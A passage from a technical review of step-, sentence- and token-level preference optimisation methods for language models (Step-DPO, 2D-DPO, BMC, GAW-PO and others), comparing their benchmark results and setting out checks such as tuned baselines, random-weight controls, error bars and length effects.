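| Ordinary rankings of two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, subsampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

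Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on another scale, so the full chain's 169-point lead over ordinary rankings means it should win about 73 percent of the time. The human judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95 percent interval for this lead runs from 4 to 247 points. But the GPT-4 judge also found a large gap.

Dividing the improvement into comparisons between adjacent versions added little. A single comparison between the original and final versions reached 1612, and the full chain scored 22 points higher, which is well within the margin of error. With the same number of pairs, the two methods were level. The annotators' feedback helped a lot because it produced much better preferred answers.

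The full protocol took little longer than ranking alone (455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419), probably because careful ranking already requires annotators to notice the faults. Agreement on rankings was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this low agreement doesn't necessarily show that annotators disagreed, because nobody had to mark every fault. For the same reason, an unmarked passage is not a reliable example of good text.

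DPO was a poor match for these data, and training on adjacent versions sometimes made the model degenerate catastrophically. The researchers tried four losses for each dataset and selected APO-down, which suits closely matched pairs, for all the edited pairs.

### Comparing next steps from the same point

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) collects preferences at the first mistake in a mathematical solution. A model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and a person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in each solution whose final answer is wrong. The model then generates several continuations from the correct steps before the mistake. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred alternative to the wrong step. Some continuations reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so people or GPT-4 may need to filter the preferred steps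 as well.

Write p for the prompt plus the correct steps so far, and z_w and z_l for the preferred and rejected next steps. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_w \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w \mid p)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_l \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l \mid p)}\right)\right].$$

This is exactly the DPO loss on two solutions that share p and stop after the next step, so the improvement comes from the data. The loss no longer penalizes correct early steps in a wrong solution, because they appear in both solutions and cancel. It also leaves out the steps after the mistake, which is sensible because they may follow logically from a false premise.

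The shared starting point also makes the Bradley-Terry comparison cleaner. In the token-level derivation of DPO, the implicit rewards of a step sum to r(z) + V\*(p, z) − V\*(p), where r(z) is the step's own reward and V\* is the value of a prefix. Both steps start from p, so V\*(p) cancels and the margin is

$$\big[r(z_w) + V^*(p, z_w)\big] - \big[r(z_l) + V^*(p, z_l)\big].$$

This is the difference between the Q-values of the two steps, and it doesn't need TBPO's correction for prefixes of different quality. *GPO* (2025) proves that if preferences between steps follow the steps' advantages under the reference model, step-level DPO has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage.

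The comparison means this only if the labels reflect where a step leads as well as whether it is true. Step-DPO's labels do so only roughly, because one successful continuation is enough to make a step eligible, even if the model would usually fail from there.

Even a step can be too coarse a unit. In the paper's example, the model has correctly reduced a problem to finding the smallest positive number that differs from −2505 by a multiple of 12. In the rejected step, the model proposes adding 12 until the result is positive, which is a valid method, but then computes −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 instead of 15. The preferred step uses division and gets 3. Step-DPO therefore penalises the valid method along with the arithmetic error.

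Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with DPO using 5,000 training examples and the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions:

| Starting model | Before (%) | DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, supervised | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B, supervised | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The lead over DPO is 40 problems for the small model and 80 for the large one. The sampling error of each score is about 0.7 points, so only the result for the large model is reasonably convincing. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs left the small model at 55.8 percent and raised the large one to 64.7.

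In another test with the 7-billion-parameter model, preferred steps written by GPT-4 gave 55.1 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for steps the model sampled itself. The gap is small, but it suggests that a stronger model needs only to find the error, not write the correction.

### Where step labels come from

Step labels were originally used to train reward models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, with each step marked positive, negative or neutral. Labellers stopped at the first mistake. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct also requires looking for its first mistake, so the researchers expected step labels to take about as much work as human outcome labels. When a program can check the final answer, however, outcome labels require almost no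 human work.

The process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many samples for 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems. On 234 newer science and maths questions, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, using the large process reward model to label the same data for training smaller reward models. The smaller models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. None of these experiments trained the model that writes the solutions.

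Much of the later work replaces human labellers with automated methods. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version of Step-DPO that judges a step by whether completions sampled from that point support a correct final answer. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), tree search has become a common way to estimate step quality, and other methods use a stronger model as the judge. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids having to search for mistakes by generating solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step.

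Researchers also disagree about how much of a solution to label. *CPL* (2024) says that labelling the first error may give more accurate preferences, but argues that it explores too few possible lines of reasoning. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, criticise Step-DPO for ignoring every step except the first error and for relying on people or GPT-4. They train a process reward model without human step labels and use it to score every step. This gives more signal per solution, but the quality of that signal depends on the reward model.

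*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a June 2026 survey, describes a recent shift in preference optimisation towards step-level supervision, although at least one method it lists still compares entire reasoning traces. It also describes structured reasoning that emerges from reinforcement learning with checkable answers alone. Step labels are therefore no longer clearly necessary for training a model to reason, at least when a program can check the answer and the model sometimes succeeds.

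### Agents that act over several turns

An agent's mistake may affect the result only many turns later. Segment-level DPO (SDPO) compares runs of turns that are longer than a single reply but shorter than the whole conversation. The two runs should also start from the same history. Otherwise, the values of their histories don't cancel, and the loss may reward the agent for having started in a better position. The loss should leave out the other speaker's words and tool output, because the agent didn't choose them.

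*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) collected step labels on 485 tasks that require tools such as web search and Python. People marked each of the model's steps as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones. The model then continued from the corrected step. Each correction produces a wrong step and a right step with the same history, which is the format Step-DPO needs.

Nath and colleagues used these pairs to test language models as judges. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the human correction 80.2 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 57.6 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a judge with 80 percent accuracy would reverse one in five training labels.

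Reward models trained on machine-labelled steps ranked a correct attempt first more often than those trained on outcomes, by 19 percent on attempts by a base model and 11 percent on attempts by a fine-tuned one.

### Sentence scores from a stronger model

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) ask GPT-4o to score every sentence of both responses for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They use a separate prompt for each aspect so that one judgement doesn't influence another. The overall score for sentence k, r_k, is a weighted average of its five scores.

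If the preferred response has five sentences and the rejected one has three, the method takes the three best sentences of the preferred response and the three worst of the rejected one. It then pairs them and makes a separate comparison for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,r_{w,k}\sum_{t \in S_{w,k}}\ell_{w,t} - \beta\,r_{l,k}\sum_{t \in S_{l,k}}\ell_{l,t}\Big)\right].$$

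S_{w,k} and S_{l,k} are the sentences in pair k, and N is the number of sentences in the shorter response. This is a Bradley-Terry model for sentences. Unlike in Step-DPO, the two sentences follow different text and may be about different things, so the values of their prefixes don't cancel.

An implementation of the formula has to transform the scores of rejected sentences, for example by using 1 − r, so that worse sentences get larger weights. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a terrible sentence gets 0.1, multiplying by the raw score removes 90 percent of its penalty.

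2D-DPO's gains over DPO are small. On Arena-Hard, it scored 30.3 percent against DPO's 29.4 with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and 27.0 against 25.9 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, it led DPO by 2.4 points with Qwen and 0.4 with Llama.

Dropping the four additional aspects and scoring only helpfulness lowered scores by at most half a point on either benchmark. The Arena-Hard result for Qwen depends on β. The best setting was 0.2, and the other four settings all scored below DPO.

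### Edited pairs from a stronger model

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BMC, in which a stronger model, GPT-4, edits only the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide. The edited version then replaces the original preferred response in training. If the original pair differs in tone and structure as well as correctness, the new pair should differ mainly in correctness.

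The method also gives extra weight to the tokens that changed. With π_θ as the token's current probability, the weight is

$$\omega_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)},\,\delta\right),$$

and unchanged tokens keep a weight of 1. With δ at 3, a changed token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.1, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 4. In rejected responses, this puts most of the penalty on the start of a bad phrase, where the model is least sure.

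Jiang and colleagues tested the edited pairs and the weights separately. The question-answering and maths results are averages over four tests each with Llama 2 7B, and the others use Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Questions (%) | Maths (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
| Edited pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
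| Weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

Edited pairs produced most of the gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but they slightly lowered the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score. They also made answers about a quarter shorter, so brevity seems to account for much of their benefit in chat. The improvement on questions with definite answers is better evidence that the edits carry useful information.

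A stronger model may be more useful for editing responses than for scoring their tokens. When Jiang and colleagues had a stronger model score each token and used the scores as weights in DPO, the question-answering average was 61.5 percent, barely above DPO's. Using Llama 3 70B as the editor instead of GPT-4 lowered the question-answering average by only half a point and the AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6. Llama 3 70B is still about ten times the size of the models being trained, so some of the gain from editing may come from learning to imitate better text. A fair control would have the same editor write the preferred answer from scratch.

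### Cost, noise and similar pairs

The routes differ in what a developer has to pay for and in what can go wrong:

| Route | Main cost | Main source of label noise | Stronger model | Similarity of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed error labels | About 6 minutes of human work per answer | Borderline cases, such as background detail | Not needed | Mostly no pairs |
| Span feedback and edits | About 8 minutes per two answers | Unmarked faults and poor rewrites | Not needed | Very high |
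| Step-DPO | One search for an error per wrong solution, plus sampling | Misplaced errors and lucky continuations | Optional, to find errors | Same opening, different next step |
| 2D-DPO | At least five scoring prompts per response | The judge's scores for single sentences | Needed as a judge | No higher than in ordinary data |
| BMC | One rewrite per pair | New errors from the editor | Needed as an editor | Moderate |

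Machine labels are cheaper than human ones, but their errors are less likely to average out, because a single judge model that is biased towards confident sentences will apply that bias to every pair, whereas four annotators will make different mistakes. A few hundred human labels on the same units would show how often the judge is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

Edited pairs are especially prone to likelihood displacement because the two responses are similar. The failures with adjacent versions show that this can happen, but similarity alone doesn't determine the outcome. Jiang and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by the edit distance between the two responses and ran DPO on each group. Training on the most similar pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 7.7 percent, training on the least similar gave 7.9 percent, and the best group in between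 gave 10.5 percent.

Editing reduced the average distance in the most similar group from 0.57 to 0.45, yet the group's win rate rose to 10.8 percent. The content of the remaining differences seems to matter more than their number. Responses at a distance of 0.45 are still far from identical, so BMC's results provide little evidence about pairs that differ by a few words.

When the edits are that small, a developer can compare the original with the final version instead of using every intermediate step. In experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues, this kept almost all of the benefit.

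## Checking that finer granularity caused the gain

A new preference loss usually changes more than how credit is divided. It can also alter the effective β, answer length and how strongly training pushes against rejected responses, and any of these can raise a benchmark score. GAW-PO, a token-weighting method from October 2026, is a useful example of how to separate these effects because it has more published controls than most.

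### How GAW-PO weights rejected tokens

GAW-PO tries to estimate how much harm a penalty on each rejected token would do to the preferred response. Write g_t for the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability and g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred response's. A small step of size η against the token changes the preferred response's log-probability by about

$$-\eta\,\langle g_t,\, g^+\rangle.$$

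If the inner product is positive, penalising the token makes the preferred response less likely. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate this product twice, once with the preferred response from the same pair and once with the average over all preferred responses in the dataset. They call the larger of the two s_t and set the token's weight to

$$\omega_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right).$$

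Tokens in the preferred answer keep a weight of 1. Suppose that in the rejected answer "25% of 20 is 5, so it costs 25", the correct "5" has the largest score, 4, and the wrong price has a score of −2. Their weights are σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(0.5) = 0.62. With β at 0.1, the first update multiplies their gradients by −0.013 and −0.031, while DPO would multiply both by −0.05.

Dividing by the largest score keeps the ratio between −1 and 1, so every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73. An error can therefore get at most 2.7 times the penalty of a correct token, and every rejected token gets a smaller penalty than under DPO. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO is close to DPO-Shift with f at about one half, plus a modest redistribution of the penalty among the rejected tokens.

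Computing a separate gradient for every token over 7 billion parameters would take too many computing resources, so the researchers attach a small adapter with about 160 million parameters and compute gradients only for the adapter. One forward-mode pass then gives the inner products for all the tokens in a response, without storing any token's gradient. They also scale up the gradients of preferred tokens that the model already predicts well, which would otherwise contribute little. This makes s_t a rougher estimate of the harm than the formula above. They calculate the weights once, before training.

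### GAW-PO against earlier methods

Dutulescu and colleagues trained every method from the same supervised OLMo 3 7B checkpoint on about 209,000 preference pairs. They used three seeds and 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning, coding and question answering:

| Method | What it changes | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | No preference training | 39.86 |
| DPO | – | 41.02 |
| IPO | Response-level loss | 40.66 |
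| KTO | Response-level loss, unpaired labels | 40.29 |
| SimPO | Response-level loss, no reference model | 40.63 |
| TIS-DPO | Token weights from two contrasting models | 41.34 |
| TI-DPO | Token weights from embedding gradients | 40.91 |
| AAO | Token weights from similarity between responses | 40.52 |
| GAW-PO | Token weights from gradient alignment | 41.99 |

TI-DPO and AAO both did worse than DPO here, although their own papers report large gains over it. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 62.3 percent for TI-DPO and 57.7 for DPO over six benchmarks and three base models. TI-DPO measures how strongly each token's embedding affects the model's most confident prediction at the end of the response. That prediction has no direct connection with what the labeller preferred. TI-DPO then mixes these scores with a bell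 curve that peaks in the middle of the response. This suits the shirt example badly, because the price comes last, where the curve is about a seventh of its peak height. A further loss term pulls a newly generated response towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one.

AAO reduces the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. The weight depends on S, the token's highest similarity to any token in that response, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is (1 − S)² when S is above an upper threshold, 1 + S when S is below a lower one, and 1 in between. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that AAO compares input embeddings, which ignore context. In the shirt example, the wrong price "25" matches the "25" in the preferred answer's "25%", so AAO gives it zero weight and removes the penalty from the only wrong token.

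As printed, AAO's similarity formula rescales each token's similarities separately and then takes their maximum, so the result is always 1. Implementers can avoid this by rescaling over the whole response pair.

Li and colleagues report that AAO raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.1 8B from 26.0 to 41.0 percent. But AAO learns its thresholds using extra losses, one of which rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. If that loss also trains the language model, some of the gain may come from this ordinary response-level remedy rather than from finer granularity. The version of AAO in the table uses fixed thresholds, which presumably leaves out the extra losses, and the table's version of TI-DPO also omits that method's extra loss term. The table's scores are therefore a fairer test of the token weights than of the complete methods.

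The team that proposed GAW-PO also tested all the competing methods itself, and it had more reason to tune its own. This is common in the field, and a new method's lead often shrinks when someone else repeats the comparison. For instance, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that the variants KTO and CPO did not beat ordinary DPO in its experiments.

The checks below are in a sensible order for a developer. The first two are the easiest ways to test for another explanation of a gain, and the last shows directly whether the method does what its name implies.

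### 1. Tune the baseline

GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points, but the methods were trained with different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. When Dutulescu and colleagues ran both at 10⁻⁵ and varied β, the methods behaved similarly at large β. The higher learning rate could therefore explain much of GAW-PO's lead at β = 0.1.

In the same sweep, DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 percent at 0.002, the lowest β tested. Lowering β added 5.83 points to GAW-PO's score, six times its original lead over DPO.

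The fairest comparison is between each method's best run. GAW-PO's best run beat DPO's, but the paper gives DPO's best score only as a point on a graph, so the size of the lead is unclear. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best β on the same benchmarks they report, which would inflate both methods' scores. Choosing β on separate questions would avoid this.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside check because it reports results from training the same supervised checkpoint with a response-level loss. The loss is a version of DPO that averages the token log-ratios in each response instead of summing them. The published scores on the same 11 benchmarks average 40.6 percent before this training and 48.6 percent after it, slightly above GAW-PO's best.

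That comparison is rough, since they used about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations, and ran their own evaluations. Their model's lead comes entirely from one maths benchmark, Omega, without which GAW-PO averages 51.4 and their model 51.1. Even so, response-level training raised the average by about 8 points in their experiments and by 1.2 in the GAW-PO table, so the DPO baseline in that table was far from the best response-level training can do.

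Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty. With averaged log-ratios and β at 5, each token in a 250-token response has an effective β of 5/250, or 0.02, the value at which ordinary DPO performed best in the sweep. Huang and colleagues similarly note that adding length normalisation to a loss effectively reduces β. Using the same β for both losses therefore doesn't make the comparison fair when the new loss changes the total weight on a response.

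The baseline should also include a likelihood term for the preferred response. *GroupDPO* (2026) starts from the same OLMo checkpoint and uses a response-level loss on groups of eight responses. With β at 2 and no likelihood term, its average on five maths tests was 42.9 percent after 300 steps but fell to 2.1 percent by the end of training. With the term, the same β gave 51.5 percent at the end. The likelihood term rescues training much as GAW-PO does at low β, but without token weights. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test DPO with a likelihood term.

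### 2. Replace the weights with uniform and random ones

Since GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses, its developers tested whether halving it everywhere would work just as well. One control gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489. The other drew each token's weight at random between 0 and 1. All three versions used β = 0.002:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | Average without HumanEval+ (%) |
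|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.52 |

Uniform weights, which treat every token the same, prevented DPO's collapse and achieved about three-quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the supervised model. Weighting tokens by gradient alignment scored 2.09 points higher than uniform weights and 3.36 points higher than random weights. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence on token-level credit assignment because β, the learning rate and the average penalty are the same in every run.

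More than half of GAW-PO's lead over uniform weights comes from HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, and there is reason to be cautious about that benchmark. The researchers tested a variant of GAW-PO that replaced the dataset's average gradient with two averages, one for each of two clusters of preferred responses. This variant still based its weights on gradient alignment, but it scored 63.01 percent on HumanEval+, about the same as uniform weights. With four clusters, the score returned to 75.63 percent. Something other than the use of gradient alignment seems to determine whether a run scores near 63 or near 75. Without HumanEval+, GAW-PO's lead over uniform weights is 1.0 point, which is small but still counts in the method's favour.

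The random control is harsher than it needs to be, because its weights range from 0 to 1, while GAW-PO's range only from 0.27 to 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights, as Hu and colleagues did for DATC, would be a fairer test. The controls were also run only at β = 0.002, so there is no evidence on whether uniform weights would have matched GAW-PO's 41.99 at the default β of 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tested TI-DPO on Llama 3.2 3B against controls with uniform and random weights. Averaged over six task categories, the full method scored 60.7 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for uniform weights and 55.2 percent for random weights. TI-DPO's weights seem clearly useful on Llama, but they gave no advantage over DPO on OLMo 3. A developer should therefore repeat the controls on their own model and data, even if the original paper includes them.

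### 3. Repeat the training and estimate the error

Suppose a model wins 30 percent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts. If each verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{805}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of √2 times that, or 2.3 points, if their results are independent. A 95 percent interval then extends about 4.5 points either way, so a 3-point gain could easily be chance. AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses, so its true error may be somewhat smaller.

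The results aren't really independent, because both models answer the same prompts and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired analysis takes the difference on each prompt first and then averages. If the two models' results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

$$2.3 \times \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

which is 1.6 points at ρ = 0.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models. Pairing costs nothing if the developer has saved the score for each prompt.

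Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. One cause is counting related answers as separate evidence. If a model answers 30 competition problems ten times each, its 300 answers still cover only 30 problems. According to *evalci* (2026), an introduction to software for such comparisons, allowing for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error.

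None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs. If the final score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point and each method is trained three times, the difference between the two methods' average scores has a standard error of 0.8 points. Three runs per method would then be too few to confirm a 1-point gain.

GAW-PO leads DPO by 0.97 points. The published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.2 for that lead if the benchmarks vary independently, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain it. However, the paper doesn't specify whether each seed was a new training run or only a new set of answers from one trained model. New answers from one model would be much weaker evidence about the loss.

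### 4. Compare the lengths of the answers

AAO's random control shows how length can mislead. With Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning, Li and colleagues found these win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Token weights | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO) | 31.30 | 22.45 |
| Random | 33.97 | 19.07 |
| AAO | 40.23 | 28.36 |

Random weights appear to improve on DPO by nearly 3 points in raw win rate, but they are more than 3 points worse after the correction for length. AAO leads on both measures, though the correction reduces its gain from 8.9 points to 5.9.

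Length also matters on tests with checkable answers, since a model that writes out more of its working may solve more problems. GAW-PO's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 7.4 to 16.8 percent when β fell from 0.1 to 0.002. Dutulescu and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so longer solutions could account for part of the gain. A plot of accuracy against tokens written, with one curve per method, would show whether they do.

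### 5. Use a second judge

Results from a single language model judge may reflect that judge's preferences. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AAO beat DPO by 13.1 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 2.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 0.6 without it. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for Arena-Hard and GPT-4.1 for AlpacaEval 2. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference in gains comes from the judge.

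To check whether a lead depends on the judge, a developer should give the same saved answers to two judges from different companies, showing each pair in both orders. If the lead appears with only one judge, people should read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. GAW-PO's benchmarks don't need a judge's preference because their questions have checkable answers, but they don't measure how well the model writes or converses.

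### 6. Count the computation

Calculating GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours, and each training run took about 40. A single GAW-PO run therefore uses as much compute as two and a half DPO runs. The weights can be reused, so over a sweep of seven settings they add 9 GPU-hours per run. A fair comparison gives DPO the same total compute, which would be enough for one or two more settings of β or the learning rate. As the first check should make clear, those extra settings could help more than the weights.

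AAO adds very little training time by comparison. Training took 78.12 minutes with it and 77.81 without it, so a developer could justify trying it for a much smaller gain.

### 7. Test whether the scores find known errors

A method that passes the first six checks may still work for some reason other than finding the right tokens. To test this directly, the developer can change one number, name or step in each of a few hundred correct responses and record where the change is, then score every token and check whether the changed ones stand out.

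*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) provides a good template for this test. It examines whether models that can revise text in any order give low confidence to corrupted tokens in a program. It measures the difference in average confidence between clean and corrupted tokens, how often the few tokens with the lowest confidence include a corrupted one, and how many of those few are clean.

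A model with a large difference in average confidence can still be poor at locating errors. Of three models, Dream-7B had the largest difference, at 0.578, but its least confident token was a real error in only 9.4 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the three.

The scores should also beat simple rules, such as picking the least probable token or the first token that differs from the preferred response. This matters especially for GAW-PO and AAO, which have access to both responses. When the two differ by a single edit, finding the edit is trivial, so the test should also include preferred responses reworded throughout.

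Dutulescu and colleagues show GAW-PO's weights on three rejected responses. In a chemistry answer, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. A rule based only on the word could not make this distinction. In a response that was supposed to contain only structured data, the formatting mark that breaks this instruction gets more weight than the one that closes the block. These examples are encouraging, but three selected cases aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

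GAW-PO would have a limited effect even if it always found the error. In a rejected response of 100 tokens with one wrong token, that token would get at most 2.7 percent of the total weight, compared with 1 percent under DPO, so correct text would still receive nearly all the penalty. The trained model is therefore worth checking too. If the weights work as intended, inserted errors should lose more probability than they do with uniform weights, and correct passages should lose less.

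The test should use a late checkpoint as well as the starting model, because GAW-PO never updates its weights. In the Se-DPO experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that only 33.6 percent of the tokens with the highest learned weights early in training were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

### What published training recipes use

Several open recipes still use response-level losses. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and found that only the last improved on the starting checkpoint overall. OLMo 3 uses the same kind of loss. So does the technical report *Limite 1B* (November 2026), which also sets β to 5 and explains the choice by the length bias of summed log-ratios. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, reports that PPO with a reward model did no better than DPO. The model's developers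 chose DPOP, a DPO variant that penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability.

Llama 3's masking of formatting tokens comes closer to a token-level loss than any of these.

Developers may never have tried finer losses, so these choices are weak evidence against them. The Tülu 3 team compared three losses, all of which work on whole responses. The recipes also show where developers have found larger gains. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put much of their effort into the preference data, including pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. After DPO, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's average on the 11 benchmarks from 48.6 to 55.0 percent.

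Token weights may also help less on pairs like these. When a much weaker model writes the rejected response, the faults are probably spread throughout it, so a method designed to find one decisive token has little advantage. GAW-PO trained on a filtered version of this dataset, so its gain might be larger on closely matched pairs.
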